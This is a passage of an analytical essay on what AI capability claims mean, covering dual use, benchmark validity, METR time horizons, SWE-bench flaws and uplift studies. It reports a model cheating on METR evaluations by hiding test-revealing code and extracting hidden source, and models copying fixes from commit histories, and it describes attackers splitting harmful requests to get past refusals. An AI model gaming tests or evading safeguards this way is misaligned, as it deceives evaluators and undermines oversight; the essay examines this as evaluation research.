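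Merrell and colleagues give rules for when someone has an "interest", but don't define the term. An organism has an interest in its parts performing their functions. A person has an interest in whatever their plans call for and whatever helps bring it about, even if they don't know about it. For example, a can of lubricant is able to silence a squeaking hinge even if the door's owner has never thought of using it.

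The interest does not have to be a decent one either. Merrell and colleagues accept that a tumour has the capability to kill someone if that person has enemies who want them dead. By the same reasoning, a model's disposition to produce hate speech is a capability because some people want hate speech, even though it sounds odd to call it an achievement.

Merrell and colleagues' most useful case is the antiviral drug remdesivir, which existed before COVID-19. Assuming that the drug works against the disease, existing batches acquired the capability to treat COVID-19 when the disease emerged and people wanted a treatment, even though the drug itself hadn't changed. Only batches made for this purpose had treating COVID-19 as their function, so two chemically identical doses could share a capability but differ in function. A capability doesn't disappear when people stop wanting it. A Betamax player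 keeps its capability to play Betamax tapes until it breaks, even if nobody wants to watch one. Unlike Millikan, Merrell and colleagues hold that the broken player has lost its function too.

The definition supports the fitness view less than it first seems to. An interest determines whether a disposition counts as a capability, but it doesn't split one disposition into two. A painter and a burglar who both want to lever something open have an interest in the same disposition of the same screwdriver.

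Merrell and colleagues allow capabilities to be more or less specific. For example, a car's capability to drive its owner places subsumes its capability to drive its owner to a sister's house. By the same reasoning, "can write persuasive emails" would subsume "can write emails that persuade people to open harmful files". These would be two capabilities, but nobody should expect a model to have the general one without the specific one.

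Merrell and colleagues restrict capabilities to what a thing can do because of its material constitution, and they say algorithms have none. M's weights are numbers that anyone with access can copy from one computer to another, so strictly the computer running M has the capability. Since every test of M runs on some computer, testers can treat "M can add" as a claim about any machine that runs M properly.

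### An ordinary email

The case for individuating capabilities by purpose and context can be set out as an argument:

1. Identical outputs can count as different acts.
2. What makes them different acts is their purpose or their setting.
3. A claim that M is able to φ is about an act, so it must distinguish acts that differ.

It would follow that two capability claims can differ even though exactly the same outputs would satisfy both.

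The best examples of identical outputs come from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their thesis is that, with a few exceptions, one cannot ask whether an AI model is safe without specifying a context. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into opening a harmful file or web page. A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could be guaranteed never to write a phishing email only if it refused to write emails at all.

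Disinformation can work similarly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately.

In another example, M is given a program and outputs a report that line 212 copies more data into a buffer than it can hold. A developer can use this report to repair the program, and an attacker can use it to break in. The developer may then ask for a corrected line, and the attacker for code that exploits the flaw. But developers also run such code to check that a repair works, so even these later outputs can be the same.

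A change of context doesn't always turn the same output into a different act, however. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is wrong whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and for memorised copyrighted text. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject has consented. Consent is a fact about the setting, which people can easily mistake for a fact about the output.

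### Which purpose makes the difference

Suppose an employee and a thief send M the same prompt, asking for a short email that reminds the recipient of a deadline tonight and tells them to open the attached file. M returns the same text to both. We can classify the two emails under the three senses of function as follows.

| Sense of function | Employee's email | Thief's email |
|---|---|---|
| What M's makers built it for | Responding to users' requests | Responding to users' requests |
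| What the output is directed at | A persuasive reminder | A persuasive reminder |
| What the email brings about in use | The recipient finishes the project | The recipient installs the thief's program |

The emails differ only in their effects, but effects don't reliably show which email is phishing. If the thief's program fails to run, it does no harm, but most people would still say that the thief sent a phishing email. If the employee attaches an infected file by mistake, it damages the recipient's computer just as the thief's program would have, but most people would call that an accident.

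Ordinary usage seems to go by the user's purpose instead. Ferrario notes that some philosophers tie the function of artifacts to the practices and goals of their users, which would fit the email well. But a tester can't detect the thief's goal from the prompt or the output. So "purpose or setting" covers at least two criteria, the user's aim and the actual effects, and they give opposite results for both the failed attack and the accident. Someone who says that M can write phishing emails should say which criterion they are using for "phishing".

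### One capability with several uses

Even if the two emails are different acts, they may be two uses of one capability. Suppose a pupil and a shopkeeper both ask M for 23 + 34, and both get 57. Narayanan and Kapoor count cheating on homework as a misuse, and point out that the model has no information about whether a task is homework. Hardly anyone would conclude that M has separate capabilities to add for shopkeepers and for cheats, rather than one capability that pupils can misuse.

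The same goes for phishing, as far as M's text is concerned. If "M can write phishing emails" means that M can write emails a thief could use, no test could show that M can do this but can't write equally convincing reminders for honest people. The word "phishing" describes a possible use, which readers may need to know about, but it adds no further fact about M. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, shouldn't aim to find out whether a model can be misused, because any model can be.

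A purpose distinguishes one capability from another when it changes what counts as success. The teacher's pupil needs an output that explains the carried 1, while the bookkeeper needs only the total, so M can succeed by one standard and fail by the other on the same sum. Once the teacher has said what she wants, we can tell the two outputs apart without knowing anything about the classroom.

The same email text can have different success conditions when it is used for different purposes. Suppose success means that the recipient opens the file. The employee's office sends M's reminder to 1,000 colleagues, and 600 of them open the file. The thief sends the same reminder to 1,000 people. The company's filter blocks 900 copies because they come from an unknown sender, and 60 of the remaining 100 recipients open the file. The success rate is 60% for the office and 6% for the thief.

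These results concern different activities, and a security officer would rather know the second figure than M's score for persuasive writing. But both figures describe M's text together with a sender, a filter and a group of readers, not M alone. Merrell and colleagues allow for capabilities that belong to a combination. If one soldier can operate targeting equipment and another can fire missiles, they can shoot down an aircraft together, though neither could alone. The capability to get harmful files past this company's defences would likewise belong to the thief and M in combination.

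Ferrario goes further and makes purpose and context part of an AI system's identity. He argues that two systems of a given kind are identical if and only if they carry out the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk, are subject to the same criteria of trustworthiness, and maintain compatible levels of trustworthiness. Under this rule, a bank can retrain its model without acquiring a new system, provided that the retrained model still meets the criteria. The rule also seems to imply that two hospitals running the same weights under different criteria have different systems. That is reasonable for a regulator who approves systems for particular settings, but it would be awkward for a researcher who wants to know what the shared weights can do, since the researcher would have to start again at each hospital.

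### Keys and locks

If the company improves its filter, the thief's success rate falls even though M hasn't changed. Many people would say that M therefore can't have lost a capability. This objection rests on the thesis that all dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that a thing has them because of how it is in itself, so a perfect duplicate would have them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) names David Lewis as a supporter of this thesis.

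The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, describes her examples in order to reject them. One is a key that can open a certain door until someone changes the lock. The key itself stays exactly the same, so its ability to open the door depended partly on something outside it. Another is a city that aircraft can destroy until its defenders build a perfect air defence system outside it. According to McKitrick, the city stops being vulnerable although nothing in it has changed.

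Park answers that the key never lost the disposition. It would still open the door if someone put the old lock back, just as an intact glass would break if someone struck it. The key can open the door because of its shape and solidity, which it keeps whatever happens to the lock. Park adds that extrinsic dispositions explain nothing. McKitrick's own account seems to leave them causally inert, and we can do without a property that makes no difference to how the key moves the lock.

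Park is right that the key opens the door because of its shape, but his test is too permissive. If we may change the lock before asking whether the key would open the door, then a bicycle key can open a bank vault, because it would if the vault had a bicycle lock. Park could allow only the original lock, but he would need a reason to treat that lock as special. The simple view of ability was also too permissive, since it counted copying answers from a prompt as adding.

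A better response separates two descriptions of what the key can do. It can open locks of a certain shape, which is intrinsic because a duplicate key could do it too. It can also open the front door of a particular house, but only while the door has such a lock. Lewis, following the philosopher C. B. Martin, makes the related point in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and jointly produce the response.

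A glass in protective packing can be described in the same two ways. The usual view is that the glass is still disposed to break when struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold instead that it is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. On their view, whether a glass is disposed to break when struck depends on whether it is packed, which contradicts the intrinsic thesis. A shipping company and a glassmaker would probably choose different descriptions, and both could make accurate predictions.

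Capability claims about models vary in the same way. As long as the question keeps its meaning, 57 is the right answer to 23 + 34 whatever M's surroundings are. But a change in surroundings can make it false that M can complete a country's tax return. If the government changes the tax rates on 1 January and M has no access to the new ones, M will enter the same numbers as before, and they will now be wrong. M can still apply the old rules, but it can't complete this year's return, because which form counts as "this year's return" depends on the world, just as which lock counts as the one on "the front door" does.

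So if the success condition for a capability refers to the model's surroundings, the capability can change when only those surroundings do. This removes one objection to the fitness view, but it doesn't show that every capability claim has a hidden context. Neither "M can apply last year's tax rules" nor "M can add two-digit numbers" has a hidden context that could change in January.

### Where safety measures belong

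Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from their examples that the main defences against misuse must be outside models. For phishing they recommend email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They don't think testing or adjusting models is useless.

In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) accepts many of their points but objects to a blanket rule. He argues that safety is sometimes a model property in the sense that intervening on the model is sometimes reasonable. At other times, he says, it makes more sense to intervene on the system around the model or on how people deploy it, and choosing well takes skill.

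This sense of "model property" is weaker than the one in the title Cullen is answering. Whether a key opens a door depends on both the key and the lock, and a locksmith can prevent it by filing down the key or changing the lock. Filing works even though opening the door isn't a property of the key alone. Similarly, a developer may reduce phishing by changing M's weights even if whether an email is phishing depends on the sender. Cullen can therefore be right about where to intervene without refuting the claim that safety depends on context. His reply does count against inferring from that claim that developers should leave the model alone.

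*Position* (2026), a later paper on limiting what models can do, recommends combining three kinds of controls because each fails in a different way: controls on the training data, on the weights or internal representations, and on the inputs, outputs and actions of the deployed system. It also lists the dual-use nature of knowledge among the unsolved problems.

### Dual use as a problem of individuation

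Knowledge or technology is dual-use if people can use it both for good and for harm. The term can suggest that a model has two capabilities, a harmful one that developers should remove and a harmless one that they should keep. Whether they can remove one and keep the other depends on whether the two involve different outputs for different inputs.

A language model's output probabilities depend on its parameters and its input, not on who sent the input or why. If a virologist and a terrorist send the same request, the model is equally likely to give each of them any particular answer. Retraining can make the model refuse both or answer both, but it cannot make the probabilities differ between them. So when the requests are identical, the weights contain no harmful capability that a developer could remove while keeping a harmless one.

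The requests will often differ at first, since someone who plans harm may ask for something plainly harmful. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how an attacker can get around a refusal by breaking the harmful request into ordinary technical questions. Each of these questions might equally come from a student, even though the attacker's larger activity differs from anything the student is doing.

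Wybitul compares three kinds of safety measure by how they treat context. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, ignores context, so it denies a virologist the same knowledge it denies a terrorist. Safety training takes context into account, but the model has to infer it from the request, and a user can lie. Filters on inputs and outputs generally have the same weakness.

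The remedy is to add information that the request lacks. Wybitul proposes checking users' credentials, such as whether they belong to a recognised research institution. A classifier would decide whether an output falls into a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system would release it only to users with the right credentials. Narayanan and Kapoor favour using an account's query history instead. A company that runs its own model can examine the hundreds of queries that one account has made, and may be able to compare them with a past attack. This is far better evidence of intent than a single query.

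Neither remedy requires separate capabilities for good and bad purposes. Wybitul sorts outputs by subject, and his "advanced virology" category covers what both the virologist and the terrorist want. He would then use credentials to sort the users. His system is still a proposal, and he leaves open which risk categories and checks to use. Credentials would also be imperfect evidence of purpose, because a researcher at a recognised laboratory may intend harm, and an amateur with a good reason to ask may have no institution to vouch for them.

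## Whether passing the test amounts to doing the task

A task's purpose matters to a capability claim when it changes what counts as success, and people can check how often that happens. If the outputs that satisfy a test's scorer (the program or person that marks them) nearly always achieve the task's purpose, a claim about inputs and outputs is enough. The bookkeeper can rely on "M outputs the exact sum for at least 99% of pairs" because all she wants is a correct total. But if many outputs pass without achieving the purpose, or achieve it without passing, the claim must also name the purpose, or readers will expect the wrong things of the model.

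Most of the evidence comes from programming, where testers can grade code automatically and then ask working developers what they think of it.

### One model, three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can take the form

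P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work, since models usually finish several times faster than people. The estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

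In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

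| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It regards values above 16 hours as unreliable in any case, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Discarding the cheating runs also left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR wrote the report under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval, though it says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

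An invented example shows how the counting rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 20 hours, and it solves four, fails three and exploits a bug in three. If the exploits count as failures, its success rate is 40%, which suggests a horizon below 20 hours. If the tester discards them, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%, and if they count as successes, it is 70%. Both of these higher rates suggest a horizon above 20 hours.

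Each scoring rule depends on what the task is taken to be. Someone who counts an exploit as a failure takes the task to be writing working software within the rules. Someone who discards the run thinks the model wasn't attempting that task, and Harding and Sharadin likewise discard outputs that weren't attempts. Counting the exploit as a success makes sense only if the task was to satisfy the scorer by any means. That would be a strange way to assess a software engineer, but in a security exercise the tester might have asked the model to get at hidden source code.

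The right rule also depends on why the model cheated. If Sol exploits bugs only where it couldn't have solved the task honestly, discarding those runs overstates its ability. If it exploits them wherever it can, counting those runs as failures understates its ability. A tester could check by fixing the bug and rerunning the task. METR suspects that prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so the 11.3-hour figure partly reflects Sol's propensity to cheat.

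METR's standard rule makes sense for anyone who wants the model to produce working software, because an exploit leaves them without it. But this argument depends on that purpose.

### Passing tests and passing review

A model that hasn't cheated can also pass a test without doing the whole task. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, such as a bug, and writes a change to fix it. The scorer then runs tests the model hasn't seen. In ordinary work, a developer submits such a change as a "pull request", and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project's code.

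METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks. METR's own staff reviewed the code and found that models often wrote code that worked but that a project couldn't use as it stood, because of its formatting, general quality or lack of tests. For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

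Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated ones. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

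They objected to some changes because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which wouldn't trouble someone who needs a program to run once. Other changes passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't properly fix the reported problem, which almost anyone would consider a failure.

METR doesn't conclude that the models can't pass review. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have. More recent models might do better.

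Figures from everyday use look more favourable. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 pull requests that coding agents opened between May and July 2025. Developers merged about 81% of them. In most cases, however, a single developer read the agent's code, fixed it where needed and merged it, and the study didn't track the code after that. METR's maintainers judged the models' changes unedited. Whether "M can write code that maintainers will merge" is true may therefore depend on whether people can edit the code first.

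Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that the final result is often not enough to judge an agent by. In their example, one coding agent passes the tests with a brittle change that nobody can review. Another isolates the fault, leaves the program's interfaces intact and recovers when a test fails. They argue that the two have not shown the same competence, and they want evaluators to score the whole sequence of actions. A maintainer could see much of this difference in the finished code. But only the record of an agent's work shows whether it notices its own mistakes, and this ability matters most to people who plan to leave the agent unsupervised.

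### Tests that reject correct work

Correct work can also fail a test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or human.

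In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description. A model that fixes the problem but gives its function another name will fail. In another case, the description covers one bug but the tests check fixes for three, so a model can fix the described bug and still get no credit.

These flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit the rest. METR's maintainers saw such flaws much less often. In a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found a valid fix for only one. The difference is probably due to selection, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, and those are more likely to have overly strict tests. For the same reason, its audit was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. METR's study mostly covered changes that had passed,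 so it was better placed to find those.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best pass rate on 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which a review using AI agents identified 200 broken tasks and a separate review by engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details the prompt never specified, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

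OpenAI has a motive to find fault with tests that its models fail, but anyone can check its main examples by comparing each problem's description with its tests.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

An output can be correct and still be poor evidence of the capability the tester had in mind. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A crude shortcut that often works on this task is to answer yes if the second sentence contains only words from the first. The shortcut fails on a pair such as "The judge who thanked the lawyer slept" and "The lawyer slept". Models that had done well on a standard test did badly on sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts like this one.

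A tester can expose such a shortcut by choosing different inputs, without considering what the judgements will be used for. Memorised answers are harder to handle, because a model may have seen the test during training. SWE-bench problems come from public projects, and developers commonly train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when the prompt gave only the problem's ID number.

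GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly call for. In its reasoning, the model correctly recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

Models can also find an answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

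A copied fix still does the task of repairing the program, and a maintainer could merge it. But the test was supposed to help people predict how the model would handle problems it hadn't seen, and copying undermines any inference from the score to new bugs, which have no published fix. Accepting only perfect repairs wouldn't solve this, because a copied fix can be a perfect repair.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

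In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. To avoid memorised answers, they tested models on puzzles whose size they could vary. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

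The models had to list their moves, and a simulator checked them. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, mostly with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving capabilities for planning.

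Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the test. Claude Opus wrote most of the paper, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors. Many readers had taken it seriously, though, and some of its arguments are stronger than others.

One argument is that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes roughly 328,000 tokens, far more than the limit allows. But a solution for 12 disks would fit, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before they reached nine. Eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. He suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit, and quotes one output that was cut short to avoid becoming too long. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that a 64,000-token limit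 never cut off an output in later Hanoi experiments. The token limit therefore can't explain most of the failures, though a tendency to abbreviate long answers might explain some.

Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing puzzle is stronger. The puzzle requires pairs of actors and agents to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues scored the models as failing it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles. But RCR Wireless (2025) points out that the models' performance had already collapsed on smaller, solvable versions. Removing the unsolvable versions would therefore correct the test but would not eliminate the collapse.

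Lawsen also changed the form of the answer, asking several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. RCR Wireless objects that producing a known program is closer to looking something up in a library than to thinking through a problem. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could well have memorised the program.

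Writing a program that solves the puzzle and carrying out hundreds of moves without a slip are different activities. Small error rates add up here, as they did in Schaeffer and colleagues' account of long sums. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the shortest solution for seven disks in 28% of attempts, for eight disks in 8% and for nine disks in less than 1%. Such slips wouldn't explain why the models wrote out less of their working on larger puzzles, so they are at most part of the explanation. *LEAD* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt contains the best strategy and the model writes down each move and the resulting position. Researchers can then tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks.

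The Decoder quotes Lawrence Chan, who asks why anyone should judge a language model by itself when products such as ChatGPT can also run code. Someone who just wants the list of moves should let the model write the program and run it, but a researcher who wants to know how reliably the model can follow a long procedure unaided should not. The collapse that Shojaee and colleagues observed is compatible with the programs that Lawsen obtained, because they concern different activities. The two papers conflict only in their conclusions about "reasoning" in general.

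### What makes a scorer better

An operationalist can reply that all these problems come from bad scorers. Testers should fix the bugs that models exploit, add the maintainers' standards, rewrite overly strict tests and remove impossible puzzles, much as Epoch corrected or removed faulty FrontierMath problems. Passing the improved test would then amount to doing the task, and nobody would need to mention a purpose.

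Improving the scorer is sound practical advice. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, it changed or removed some that were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. But to improve a scorer, someone has to decide which outputs it should accept, and they can't use the old scorer to decide that.

For some tasks, the correct answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. For example, 23 plus 34 is 57, and the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six pairs and a boat that holds three. For these tasks, a claim about inputs and outputs is usually enough once someone has checked the answer key.

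Software is different. OpenAI says perfect tests would fully verify correct functionality, ignore unimportant implementation details and resist shortcuts. Which details are unimportant depends on the user. A function's name doesn't matter to someone who only runs the finished program, but it does to a developer whose other programs call that function. Similarly, a scorer that enforces a project's style rules is better for maintainers who will work with the code for years, and worse for a scientist who needs a script for one afternoon. Maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass, so a pass rate alone is misleading for anyone who wants code they can merge.

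The operationalist can write the purpose into the success condition, for example by requiring that a maintainer would accept the change. The claim then tells readers what they need to know, because it includes the purpose. The written rule may still miss something its author didn't foresee, such as a submission that contains code to reveal the hidden tests. When METR flags such a run, several people review it and decide whether to change the score. They can't rely on the scorer's result, because they are checking whether the run should have passed.

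## Whether a model tested alone shows what people can do with it

Even a test with a perfect scorer usually tests only M, but many claims that worry governments are about people who use M. For example, the claim that a chatbot could help an amateur make a weapon is about what the amateur could do with the chatbot, rather than what the chatbot would do itself. Such claims have the form "U is able to φ using M", where U is a user or a group of users. Harding and Sharadin leave the analysis of these claims to another paper.

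People may be able to φ with M even if M cannot φ by itself, as with the inexperienced programmer and the malware. Conversely, a model that can explain how to treat a burn won't help someone who doesn't think to mention the burn.

### The difference a model makes

People who study such claims usually want to know about uplift, which is how much more a given person or group can do with a model than with the other tools they have. To measure it, a tester gives the same task to two similar groups, one with its ordinary tools and one with those tools plus the model, and compares the results.

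Suppose the task is to complete a tax return without errors. The tester recruits 200 people who have never done one and 200 accountants. Half of each group gets a search engine and the official guidance, and the other half gets M as well.

| Group | Correct without M | Correct with M | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 60% | 50 points | 6 |
| Accountants | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 1 |

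M helps the novices a great deal and the accountants not at all, and no test of M alone could show this. If the tester gives M all the documents, it might complete 80% of the returns correctly. Novices using M do worse than that because some forget to mention a second job, and accountants using M do better because they catch its mistakes.

Uplift also depends on what other help is available. If the tax office opens a free website that lets 55% of novices complete a correct return, M's uplift for novices falls from 50 points to 5. M hasn't changed, and 60% of novices still succeed with it, so the claim "novices can complete a tax return using M" can stay true despite the fall in uplift.

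Researchers face the same choice of baseline. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which novices attempted biology problems on a computer with or without language models. For one long virology problem, the researchers gave the novices the published paper that documents the method. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the uplift they could measure, because nobody in the control group had to find the paper.

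### What safety thresholds describe

Large AI developers publish frameworks, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that commit them to stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of capability. According to a press report, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and the Critical level if it could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A High model needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

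"Existing" and "new" both refer to what people could do before the model was available, so applying either level requires a baseline. Other wording mentions users directly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the risk that a model could enable large cyberattacks by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes similar commitments. OpenAI undertook to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, meaning help beyond what they would otherwise have had. The question in Anthropic's March 2025 policy was whether a model could "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

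Some thresholds are about what the model itself can do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It explained that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A claim like this has the form "M is able to φ", even though a person may have started the model.

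The wording may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

Much of the evidence developers offer is about models, even where the threshold is about users. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily people shift from users to models. It defines a model's harmful capabilities as its capacity to enhance a user's ability to cause harm, then suggests benchmarks such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, as indicators. A high score on WMDP shows that a model can pick the right answers, but no user takes part in the test.

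Company reports have similar gaps. Bowen and colleagues quote Meta's statement that it had detected no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors from Llama 3.1, and object that the company didn't explain how it had checked. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a Google test in which experts judged whether the company's models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions, but didn't try to do anything with the answers.

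Rules don't necessarily require developers to test a model with people. The European Union's AI Act leaves many details to a Code of Practice. The second draft of that code, as Bowen and colleagues describe it, asked developers to compare a model's risk with and without safety measures, and to evaluate capabilities separately from propensities such as refusing dangerous requests. A developer could do all of this without recruiting any users.

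### From a score to a threshold

Suppose M gets 90% on a set of written biology questions. To conclude that M would let novices do dangerous laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, someone has to assume all of the following:

1. M's help with the actual work would be as good as its answers to the questions.
2. Novices would get that help out of M.
3. They would be able to carry it out.
4. Most of them would have failed with a search engine and textbooks.

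The score bears on the quality of M's help, and only indirectly even there. It provides no evidence about the novices.

A company that can't check every assumption in time may base its conclusions on what it can't rule out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, the company said it believed Astra did.

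"We cannot rule out that M is able to φ" is a statement about the evidence, and it can be true of a model that isn't able to φ. A company that had run no tests could say it of any model. Treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold is a precaution, and a sensible one if missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than a false alarm. But the classification isn't a measurement of what the model can do. Two companies could classify equally capable models differently just because one had run more informative tests.

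### Getting the help out of the model

The clearest measurement of how much of a model's knowledge reaches its users comes from a study of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 UK adults read short medical scenarios and imagined facing them at home. They had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

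The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up.

| Where the condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the answer of the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
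| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because participants told the models too little. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's opening message left out relevant information. The models' replies also contributed to the loss. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

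Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly higher.

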